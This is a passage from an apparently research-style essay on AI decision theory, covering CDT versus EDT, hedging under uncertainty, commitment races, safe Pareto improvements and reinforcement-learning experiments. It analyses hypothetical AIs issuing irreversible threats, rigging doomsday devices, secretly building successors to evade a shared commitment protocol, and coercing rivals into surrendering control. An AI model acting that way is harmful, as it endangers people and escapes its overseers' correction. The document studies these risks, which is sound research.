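Two AIs that start with different decision theories might not agree even after long reflection. In a recent online discussion of Eli Tyre's question about why a seed AI would not find and fix its own decision theory, one participant suggested that decision theories are probably more like values than like empirical beliefs. Intelligent beings with different values need not come to share them, and on this view there is no reason to expect them to settle on the same decision theory either. For instance, CDT agents and EDT agents turn themselves into different kinds of agents.

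A second participant found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence would reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. Others pointed out that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate only with copies that its rewrite could influence.

The second participant accepted that agreement would be incomplete, but argued that the same is true of beliefs. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads 90% of the time. One observer starts out 50% confident that it is biased, another 1% confident, and a third certain that it is fair. After 20 heads in a row, the first two are both more than 99.9% confident that the coin is biased, while the third is still certain that it is fair. Observers converge only if they start in the same broad class. The second participant thought decision theories might behave similarly, and guessed that the minds people actually meet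 would fall into one class, but had little confidence in this because nobody has studied it.

The comparison with a coin fails in one respect. Heads are more likely if the coin is biased, so each toss favours one hypothesis over the other. An AI that watched a thousand people play Newcomb's game would see one-boxers get rich, but causal and evidential decision theorists equally expect that result. The observation can't favour either theory unless the AI already accepts that winnings are the right test. If AIs do converge on a decision theory, it will have to be mostly through arguments.

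Values may be less fixed than the comparison suggests. The second participant pointed out that a mind usually knows only part of what it wants and has to reason a great deal to work out the rest. That reasoning draws on its views about evidence and decisions, so minds that agree about those could also come closer in their values.

The person who had compared decision theories to values also suggested, as a precaution, making an AI "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would try to avoid acts that rely on a decision theory people might reject on reflection, and would help people sort out their own problems in decision theory. This suits decisions that an AI can put off, such as whether to spend resources on cooperation with distant civilisations. It gives less guidance when every option relies on a disputed theory. For example, if the virus in Retro Blackmail has already been released,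 the AI must pay or refuse, and CDT and FDT give different answers.

Even the way people do philosophy may be partly like a value. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes philosophers as going back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to do this, at least in ethics, and that people's way of doing it depends partly on how human minds happen to work. Teaching an AI to do philosophy well might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. This would change Dai's picture of a basin around correct metaphilosophy, because there might be no correct method for an AI to arrive at, only one that people would endorse.

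Carlsmith separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it, much as Dai asks for both competence and motivation. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the ability eventually, since they will be better than humans at everything else, and he thinks disposition is the main problem. He lists decision theory among the subjects where an AI's bad reasoning might cause a catastrophe, in this case by affecting how it handles conflicts and negotiations. But he doesn't think people have to answer the questions in these subjects now, or even know what procedure would answer them. He would first build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to help with the harder questions.

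Dai replied that AIs might overtake people in most fields while still lagging in philosophy, and that by then it would probably be too late to stop. He later saw a slim chance of avoiding this if the AIs realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood why that mattered. He also argued that much human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers so often contradict each other. In decision theory, an AI that learned from the specialists would learn mainly from people who take both boxes, and if they are mistaken, it could become very good at defending their mistake.

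### Judging a method without an answer key

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which they can apply to Newcomb's problem even though solving it never helped our ancestors reproduce. Training an AI to reason well in general might similarly enable it to think about such problems. The blogger puts the chance that AIs could in principle discover the right answers to important moral questions at perhaps 60%, but concedes that reflection may only make an AI's beliefs consistent with one another. An AI with the wrong starting points would then remain wrong, and son-of-CDT already has this kind of consistency.

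One proposal in the essay relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can write. Human philosophers would grade AIs until some of them were slightly better philosophers than their graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward skill in reasoning rather than agreement, since otherwise each generation would only inherit its graders' opinions. The drawback is that skill may not favour any one conclusion. The essay allows that an ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. Likewise, the final generation might include a two-boxer and a one-boxer who are equally good philosophers.

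The essay describes a plan by Carl Shulman as arguably the most promising. People would train several superintelligences to follow different rules of reasoning. One might put more weight on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple theories. People would test them all on questions in mathematics, physical science and forecasting whose answers can be checked, then trust the most successful ones to answer questions that nobody can check.

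Testing an AI's forecasts could expose bad habits of reasoning, but this method is hard to apply to decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, an AI can correctly predict that one-boxers will leave with the million whether it accepts CDT or EDT. People could instead reward the AI that wins the most money when it plays. That test would favour one-boxers, but anyone who used it would have decided in advance that whoever wins more money chose rationally.

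A dialogue in DiGiovanni's *Clarifying 'wisdom'* (2025) makes a similar point about evidence. Two copies of an AI that excels at everything with objective feedback are considering whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One copy estimates the probability that distant agents decide as it does at 0.213, and defends its method of estimation by saying that the method has worked before. The other replies that principles can't "work", because they define what counts as working. They agree to consult their developers' old opinions and idealise them, but then discover that they don't know what "idealise" means. An AI that maximises U′ has the same problem.

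DiGiovanni calls the subjects that trouble the two copies "wisdom concepts". People's views on a wisdom concept help determine what would count as a catastrophic mistake, and nobody can clearly verify which views are more correct. Examples include decision theory, the methods of philosophy itself, what makes a belief rational, how to allow for possibilities one has not thought of, and what an agent should conclude from its own existence and observations.

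Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer found that CDT can permit one-boxing if the agent has unusual beliefs about whether it might be the predictor's model of it, so a mistake in those beliefs could look like a mistake in decision theory. Two agents that both follow EDT can still disagree about whether "deciding" to cooperate with distant agents means adopting a general commitment or performing one cooperative act, and the answer affects how much evidence the decision gives about what others do.

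DiGiovanni argues that people cannot hand all of this work to AIs, because the first AIs they rely on will pass their attitudes on to their successors. An AI might not want to overpower anyone, and might do excellent work wherever people can check it, but still start from views about decision theory that people would reject after reflection. More thinking would then lead it from bad assumptions to bad conclusions. One suggested safeguard is to let the AI revise its plans as its idea of a good plan improves. If people relied on copies of human minds instead, they would still have to choose which humans to copy, and competition might favour some philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merits. DiGiovanni does not say how much of the work people should finish first.

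### Acting without knowing which theory is right

An AI that never settles the question could still avoid some of the losses by hedging, which means weighting each theory by how likely it is to be right and how much is at stake if it is. In MacAskill and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, an agent chooses between taking only box B and taking both boxes, and its choice determines how many people receive a cure for a fatal disease. Box A always holds one dose. The agent cannot see inside box B, which holds ten doses if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected the agent to take only box B, and is otherwise empty.

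| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Take both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

Under EDT, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1, so one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by exactly one life. Someone who is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT therefore weighs 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives in favour of one-boxing against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives in favour of two-boxing, so she should take both boxes. She should take only box B if one-boxing's advantage under EDT were more than 11.25 times as large, which is more than 99 lives.

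Other people's choices can raise the stakes that far. Suppose agents elsewhere face the same problem, and the woman's decision to one-box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to one-box. Each such agent adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT, so 1,025 of them add the missing 90.2 lives. They add nothing under CDT, because her choice does not affect theirs. MacAskill and colleagues think 1,025 is easy to exceed, and cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain ten million billion future lives. They conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends even if she is much more confident in CDT. The same reasoning works for FDT, which also takes account of non-causal correlations.

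The case for hedging rests partly on people's judgements about particular examples. In one, the opaque box might hold a million doses of the cure, and taking the second box as well gains only a stick of gum. Leaving the gum seems sensible even to someone who thinks CDT is probably right. In another, the second box certainly holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and a stick of gum if an infallible predictor expected one-boxing. EDT still favours one-boxing, but only for the sake of the gum, and most people would take both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues found in a study with others that people were likewise more willing to one-box when more was at stake under EDT.

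Comparing the theories requires assuming that a life saved counts equally under both. MacAskill and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that CDT and EDT disagree about which probabilities to use, not about how good the outcomes are. They answer the objection that it biases the result towards EDT with a counterexample. An agent raising money for charity can take a box that may hold $20,000, or take both the box and a certain $10,000. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the sums and gives the proceeds to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. Under CDT, she still gains $10,000 by two-boxing. Under EDT, her gain from one-boxing falls from $9,600 to $4,800, because her one-boxing is evidence that her twin will one-box too. If she finds the two theories equally likely, hedging favours CDT.

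An AI that hedges still needs a rule for weighing the theories against each other, and it might be as unsure about that rule as about the theories. If it uses a further rule to choose between rules, it might be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

If the stakes are large enough, further philosophy can fail to change what an AI does. Suppose the universe is infinite. On one leading way of comparing infinite outcomes, any confidence in EDT above zero is then enough to make one-boxing the better choice, so an AI that hedges between EDT and CDT would keep acting as EDT recommends however strong the case for CDT became. This way of comparing outcomes has problems, though, since it can conflict with the principle that a world is better if someone in it is better off and nobody is worse off.

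Hedging would still correct the mistake that logical decision theorists see in Son-of-CDT. At 7am, an AI with even 1% confidence in EDT, which is well above the threshold of 1 in 980, would write "one-box" for the 6am predictor. But its designers would have to give it some confidence in EDT. If they built an AI that followed only CDT and let it decide at 7am whether to become a hedger, it would write Son-of-CDT instead, because it would calculate that a hedger takes one box from the 6am predictor and so ends up $1,000 poorer.

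## What irreversible commitments might an AI make before it corrects itself?

An AI that would eventually correct its decision theory, by calculation or by philosophy, might first do something it cannot undo. That would satisfy the fourth premise of the case for settling decision theory in advance, even if the flaw would have done little harm in the long run. Commitments are the main worry, because an AI often has the strongest reason to make them when it knows least. A CDT agent, for example, has reason to rewrite itself within a fraction of a second, before anyone else can predict what it will do.

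### How a commitment race works

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. Reputation usually restrains both tendencies. For example, a child who hands over her lunch money invites more bullying, so she has reason to refuse. But reputation may not matter much if the stakes are high enough, and then whoever commits first can dictate terms to everyone who commits later.

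In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table shows what one of them gets.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 3 | 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 4 | 0 |

If one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, he does best to swerve, which gets him 1 instead of 0 and gets her 4.

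Now suppose that neither can see whether the other still has a wheel, and each is 60% confident that the other will swerve. Going straight is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, and swerving is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. Each therefore throws out the wheel, and they crash and get 0 each, when they would have got 3 each by swerving. With these payoffs, going straight looks better to any driver who is more than 50% confident that the other will swerve.

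A driver could also keep her wheel and wait to see what the other driver does. If he doesn't know that she is waiting, waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8, which is better than throwing out the wheel. But if he finds out, he will go straight and she will get 1. If he finds out that she has thrown out her wheel, he will swerve and she will get 4. Let *e* be the probability that he learns what she has decided while he can still respond. Throwing out the wheel is then worth 2.4 + 1.6*e* and waiting is worth 2.8 − 1.8*e*, so throwing it out is better when *e* is above about 12%. For programs that others can copy and inspect, *e* might easily be higher than that.

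The winner doesn't have to be the first to commit in time. As Kokotajlo explains, each agent learns about the others at its own pace and yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it decides. If an AI simulates a distant rival and finds that the rival has already committed itself, the AI is in the position of the second driver, even if the rival won't exist for another million years.

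A better decision theory does not end the race to commit. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have reason to do it as early as possible. Martín Soto argues that an FDT agent that doesn't know everything can still fall into a race if its beliefs at the time imply that it should commit without further thought.

### What an AI could lock in too early

In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a hypothetical negotiation between two AIs over the values of a successor. One submits a program that demands a 50% share whatever happens. The other submits a program that demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if the first AI refuses. The second AI might have chosen this threat because its decision theory at the time implied that rivals would give in. If it later found a better theory, it might see that carrying out the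 threat gains it nothing, but by then it could not change the program.

The same agenda describes two AIs that can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has built. If both build such a successor before either has checked, the successors will demand 120% of the resource. The original AIs could still improve their own decision theories, but they would have already handed the negotiation to successors that can't improve theirs.

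Even AIs that only want to protect themselves can get stuck with harmful commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies severely, but define bullying slightly differently. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and treat any larger demand as bullying. The other might use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Because of this difference, they go to war when they meet many years later.

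The two standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose the AIs are dividing a region of space. The first AI gains 1 point for every 1% it gets. The second gains 2 points for every 1% but cannot use more than half, so each could gain at most 100 points. Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each AI half the region (50 × 100 = 5,000). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of its maximum, so the first gets two thirds of the region and the second gets one third, worth 66.7 points to each. If the first AI insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second insists on Nash's, they claim two thirds and a half, which is more than the whole region.

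An AI can also bind itself to a belief. Suppose it expects to play Chicken against many rivals. It thinks 10% of them have already bound themselves to go straight, and the rest will read its policy and go straight only if that would make it swerve. Always going straight is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, while swerving whenever a rival goes straight is worth 1. If the AI becomes updateless and freezes this estimate, it will always go straight. If 90% of its rivals have in fact bound themselves, the policy is worth only 0.4, but the AI will keep following it and crashing, just as the updateless agent burns money for an imaginary benefactor.

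Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI could fail to foresee such disasters, because it must weigh the benefits of thinking longer against those of committing sooner, and the benefits of committing sooner will lead it to commit much earlier than would otherwise be sensible. The AIs would all be better off if everyone waited, but each gains by committing before the others. AIs can also bind themselves more easily than people can, by changing their own code. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He points out that this could have gone very badly if she had been able to make the threat binding.

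Brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs may not avoid them. He says that people do behave this way when no authority restrains them, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about their reputation. His argument is informal, and he is not certain that the problem is big.

### How long should it think first?

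Wei Dai warns that thinking too little leads an agent to terrible choices, while thinking too much weakens its bargaining position. This applies to any AI in a race. An AI that thinks for too long may work out what its rivals have committed to, and then it will have reason to yield.

An AI can hardly think about a negotiation without learning about the other side. Soto points out that guessing what a rival will do is already a rough simulation of the rival, and that even thinking about general incentives can reveal something. An AI with only vague opinions might see this learning as a danger and commit immediately to avoid learning more. Abram Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the less informed decision.

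Choosing how long to think can itself be a game of Chicken. Suppose two AIs can each think for an hour or a year, and that hasty mistakes cost an AI 0.5 on average:

- **If both take a year**, they reach a fair agreement and get 3 each.
- **If only one takes a year**, it learns what the other has committed to and yields. It gets 1 and the hasty one gets 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.
- **If both take an hour**, they make incompatible commitments and get 0.

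Let *p* be an AI's probability that its rival will take a year. Rushing is worth 3.5*p*, and taking a year is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so rushing is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. The loss from rushing raises the threshold from one half to two thirds, but an AI that expects its rival to take a year will still rush.

Dai warned that if several developers build AIs of this kind, they will face the same temptation. Each will have reason to give its own AI less thinking time than would otherwise be best, so that the AI can commit sooner and is less likely to learn first what the others have committed to. Dai wanted to avoid this arms race but did not know how.

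### Can a good reasoner stay out of the race?

An AI that has not committed itself can still act on what it learns, and this flexibility has value. The driver who waits unobserved expects 2.8, more than she could get by committing to either move. Soto mentions that flexible AIs might also outlast those that commit early, which bet everything on their first beliefs. Gamblers who bet like that tend to go broke even if each bet favours them. But flexible AIs might lose most of their resources to bullies, and Soto does not know which effect would be larger.

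A flexible AI could protect itself by being hard to predict. Someone suggested in reply to Soto that it could base its decision on random numbers or on obscure details of its own history, so that predicting it would take a rival more resources than the prediction was worth. This would lower *e* in the calculation above. It would not help against a rival that had made an irreversible commitment without trying to predict the AI.

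Yudkowsky objects that a sound updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so learning of a rival's commitment does not force it to yield. He allows one exception, a perverse rival that punishes the agent just for knowing something. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn as much as it likes, but thinks it is hard to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. If its move depends on the rival's, the rival can exploit it. If it doesn't, both may refuse to yield and crash. The agent has to make this decision using its prior, and two agents with different priors may make incompatible choices.

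Yudkowsky also thinks that races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. An agent can give in just rarely enough that bullies gain nothing, as he recommends for unfair demands in the ultimatum game. A driver who sees that her rival has thrown out his steering wheel could swerve slightly less than 75% of the time. The rival would then average slightly less than the 3 he would get if both swerved, so he has no reason to throw out the wheel. The driver averages about 0.75 against such a rival, instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving.

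This policy also reduces fighting when the AIs disagree about what is fair. In the division of space, the second AI thinks the first deserves 50 points, but the first demands 66.7. If the second accepts slightly less than 75% of the time (50 ÷ 66.7), they fight about a quarter of the time rather than always.

The policy deters only rivals that foresee it and care about the result. A rival might have committed itself because it expected most agents to give in, and resistance cannot then change what it does. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he has more recently said that he expects advanced AIs to handle threats at least as well as people do. He notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Another participant in the discussion replied that AIs that learn from people, or defer to them, may be no better than people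 at resisting threats. A successful bully could also demand far more than a ransom. It could make its victim build an AI that serves the bully and hand over control to that AI.

An online essay from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that superintelligences don't need to hurry to commit. An AI loses its chance to commit freely when it looks at what a rival has committed to. It must also commit before it has used so much computing power on the decision that rivals can no longer simulate it and read its commitment. Until then, it can keep thinking as long as it doesn't simulate its rivals.

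Each AI would then commit without looking, and would limit how severely it punished the other for asking too much. In the essay's example, two AIs divide a pie and each demands 51%. Each destroys anything above 49% that the other takes, and then a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. (Without the second penalty, an AI could safely demand 70% in the hope of meeting a rival that asks for only 30%.) If both demand *d*% and end up with *x*%, then

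*x* = (100 − *d*) − 0.5 × (*d* − *x*), so *x* = 200 − 3*d*

If both sides demand 51%, each gets 47%, and if both demand 55%, each gets 35%. The successors that both insist on 60% would get 20% each. Small overlaps therefore reduce each side's share only slightly, but the method relies on superintelligences guessing each other's demands quite accurately.

Within days, the essay's author found a potentially fatal flaw. An AI could improve its commitment by adding an exception to yield to any rival that bound itself without knowing about the exception. This avoids some fights, and it can't encourage rivals to bind themselves blindly, because any rival that knows about the exception doesn't qualify for it. But if AIs generally add the exception, a rival that binds itself blindly will win, and the race begins again. The author also came to doubt that an AI could reliably avoid imagining its rivals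 by accident.

Soto doubts that greater intelligence will be enough to prevent commitment races. A superintelligence will know much more game theory than people do, but its problems will also be harder because it will be dealing with other superintelligences. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into these races.

### Commitments that an AI can take back

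An AI could avoid the worst outcomes if it could cancel a commitment on finding that it clashed with a rival's. In a game of Chicken, for example, it might commit to going straight unless its rival has already committed to doing so. The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda explains that an AI might still leave out this escape clause, because a rival that sees it will exploit it by making high demands.

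One proposed protocol tries to solve this by making every commitment provisional at first:

1. The AIs publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, which records the time of each.
2. A commitment takes effect only after a fixed period, such as a minute, and its maker can decide to cancel it before then.
3. The maker submits that decision in a sealed form, so that it can't use the decision to put pressure on anyone. Anybody who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
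4. An AI can make its decision depend on an earlier committer's decision, but not on a later one's.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob does the same a second later without having seen her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can cancel his commitment if Alice keeps hers. If he does, she gets 4 and he gets 1.

An additional rule would let Alice make her decision depend on a later promise by Bob. If the payoffs are in money, he could promise to pay her 1.5 if they both swerve. She would end up with 4.5 and he with 1.5, so both would gain.

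The protocol does not stop AIs from racing, because Alice still benefits from being a second faster, but a near-tie no longer has to end in a crash. Bob might keep his commitment anyway to gain a reputation for ruthlessness. The greatest difficulty is getting everyone to use the system. An AI could bind itself outside it, for instance by secretly building a successor, and civilisations that never communicate have no system in common.

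### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to accept that negotiations may fail and reduce the damage when they do. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. They could keep the same demands but replace the war with a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

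DiGiovanni and colleagues study AIs that negotiate by submitting programs that can read each other. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults clash, the programs look for a better outcome that both accept, and follow their defaults if they don't find one. Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for employers who prefer different times. Each employer values their own favourite time at 3 and the other's at 1. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get 0. The assistants could agree beforehand that if they both insist, they will choose a third time, which is worth 1 to each employer.

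An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. The fallback in this example gives each employer as much as she would get in her *worst* efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the AIs expect of each other, neither loses by offering a fallback of this size.

In Chicken, the corresponding fallback is also worth 1 to each driver. They could achieve this average by agreeing to both swerve with probability one-third and crash otherwise. A driver who refuses to swerve for someone going straight would then get 1, the same as if she had given in. This fallback therefore doesn't reward her for holding out, whereas a fallback of 3 would.

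But even this fallback can change how people drive. Suppose two drivers are each 40% confident that the other will swerve. Without the fallback, going straight has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and swerving has an expected value of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so both swerve and get 3. With the fallback, going straight gives a driver 4 if the other swerves and 1 if the other goes straight, while swerving gives 3 or 1. Going straight is now never worse than swerving, so both go straight and get only 1.

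The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that rivals might impose to guard against this sort of problem. Under participation independence, an AI makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known from the beginning that the other side would not take part. The cautious drivers choose without seeing each other's choices, so they automatically meet the first condition. They violate the second, because they would have swerved if they had known there would be no fallback. The agenda leaves open whether rivals need to insist on the second condition. To check either condition, rivals might have to verify what an AI would have done in circumstances that never arose.

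The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues also makes the demanding assumptions that the AIs can read each other's code exactly, that they commit independently, and that they expect no punishment for being willing to renegotiate. According to the agenda, one of the paper's algorithms also needs revising because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to improve outcomes without changing anyone's incentives. The players commit to carrying out a particular real outcome for each result of a substitute game, then play that game with tokens. Its payoffs are a rescaled version of the original ones, so the players should play it the same way, but no result is worse for anyone than the corresponding result in the original game.

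In this version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9 and swerving together gives each 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. One driver also has an option she would never normally choose, which can give the other driver 8 and herself 0. By using this option and compensating each other, the drivers can turn every payoff *v* into 0.5*v* + 2.5. A crash then gives each driver −2, and swerving together gives each 4. If only one swerves, that driver gets 3 and the other still gets 5.

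The simpler Chicken with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 does not allow this. When both drivers swerve, neither can get more than 3 without the other getting less, so the rescaling must leave 3 unchanged. Raising 0 to 1 on the same scale would then lower 4 to about 3.67, making a driver who would have got 4 worse off. A theorem by Sauerberg and Oesterheld implies that no suitable substitute game exists even if the drivers can also commit to destroying some of their winnings. They find that if an outsider buys a financial contract tied to the result, an improvement becomes possible in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

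An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal, a new goal that rivals can threaten instead of its real ones. For example, the stock-trading AI in Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail cases could be made to dislike the deletion of a worthless file. The researcher blackmailing it could then threaten to delete the file instead of crashing the market, which would save her $150 million if she had to carry out the threat. The AI must give in to the new threat as readily as to the old one, or she would have no reason to switch. If it refuses and she deletes the file, nobody suffers real harm.

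Safe Pareto improvements of this kind do not take away the blackmailer's advantage, since an AI that would have paid her still does. The AI may also have to adopt them early, because surrogate goals arguably work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that a hasty commitment could rule them out. It plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments. Developers could also rule out these improvements by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone, nobody will be left to approve a surrogate goal. The center adds that an AI's views on decision theory could affect whether it wants safe Pareto improvements, and that those views do not correct themselves.

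### Letting new ideas change old commitments

Some commitments go wrong because the AI had not thought of a possibility when it made them. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond when a new possibility occurs to it. A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with had it thought of the possibility then, and follows the policy that would have been best by that prior.

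In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first and always foresees her policy. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She adopts the policy of going straight whatever he does, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. Then she sees the predictor going straight, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning he goes straight whatever he foresees.

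A closed-minded Alice crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability *c* she should originally have given to crazy predictors. Under that prior, always going straight had an expected value of −10*c* and being willing to swerve had an expected value of −1, so she swerves if *c* is above 10%. She is still updateless because she corrects her original beliefs to include the possibility she missed, but does not treat the predictor's move as evidence about which kind he is.

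A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, getting −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising it would leave her open to exploitation, but then she would crash into any predictor who really was crazy. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot both always avoid exploitation and always follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer the agent that is sometimes exploitable.

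A critic objected that a bully could threaten an open-minded agent and wait for the new idea to make it give in. Someone replied that rivals gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. The agent may still close its mind. Macé and colleagues note that rivals may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment, so an open-minded agent could have the same reason as before to bind itself early.

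An open-minded agent also needs a way to choose its revised prior. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, observes that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities. A popular rule is to preserve the ratios between old probabilities. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow before it occurred to her that it might hail, she should still think so afterwards. But the rule does not determine how likely hail is, or the value of *c* that Alice needs to decide whether to swerve.

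## Does the argument apply to AI systems that are trained?

A CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7am uses a formula to compare possible successors and rejects those that score badly. The developers of today's leading AI systems do not write such a formula. They train a neural network to predict human text, then adjust its weights to make highly scored behaviour more likely. The resulting system may one-box or two-box depending on how Newcomb's problem is worded, with no single rule behind both answers.

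In an online discussion of whether superintelligences would end up with a sane decision theory, one participant argued that only an AI built to maximise a formal goal needs to be given a decision theory. A trained AI would start as a jumble of habits and motives, much like a person, and would work out a decision theory later, as it made itself coherent. Another participant expected AIs to pick up pieces of FDT from people, who vote even though a single vote almost never decides an election. This participant thought the AIs would keep those pieces on reflection because they are useful.

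Even an AI without a formula for making decisions needs some way to judge changes to itself. If training gave it the habit of treating other parties' choices as fixed, it would judge those changes much as a CDT agent does, and could stop correcting itself at the same point.

### What simple learners settle on

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. One might expect this to produce one-boxers, since they get the million. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested simple learners in Newcomb's problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they did learn whichever act had the highest expected utility.

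*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) argues that the outcome depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary learning problem. The learner earns more on average when it one-boxes, so it learns to one-box. But a program can choose at random, and someone who has read its code may know its probabilities without knowing the result of the next draw. Bell and colleagues consider this second case more realistic for AI.

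In their version, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *p*.

| Learner's chance of one-boxing | Average reward when it one-boxes | Average reward when it two-boxes | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

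The learner keeps an estimate of what each act earns and mostly takes the act with the higher estimate. In every row, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner learns by trial and error to two-box more often, as the causal decision theorist's dominance argument recommends. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's earnings gradually fall from 10 towards 5.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result about learners of this kind. Suppose the learner never entirely stops trying any act, its estimates become accurate, and it eventually takes only the acts with the highest estimates. If it settles on a policy at all, that policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each act it takes is the best one available *given* that the learner has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable.

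The result has exceptions. A learner that stops exploring early can keep one-boxing forever because it never learns that two-boxing would earn more. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the best, is to choose each city with equal probability. A learner that always strongly favours whichever city currently looks better can't settle on this policy. One that chooses more evenly when its estimates are close can often find such a policy if it reduces its randomness slowly enough.

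The same mistake could arise with driverless cars. Suppose a car is randomly assigned to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. It has fewer accidents on careful days, and other drivers treat it the same on both kinds of day, so careful driving looks better. Once many careful cars are on the road, other drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of them. Comparing days never reveals this disadvantage, because it comes from the car's policy rather than from what it does on a particular day.

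### Training a language model against its copies

Bell and colleagues studied simple programs that estimate the value of each act. Developers of language models usually adjust the probabilities of whole answers directly instead. The same pressure can still arise, because every answer in a batch comes from the same weights. In 2024 Oesterheld and others asked whether this kind of training would make a language model favour CDT in general, even on abstract questions.

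*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. Each prompt described the other player as another instance of the model with the same weights and instructions. Cooperating in effect took 1 point from the model and gave its copy 2, so each would get 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected.

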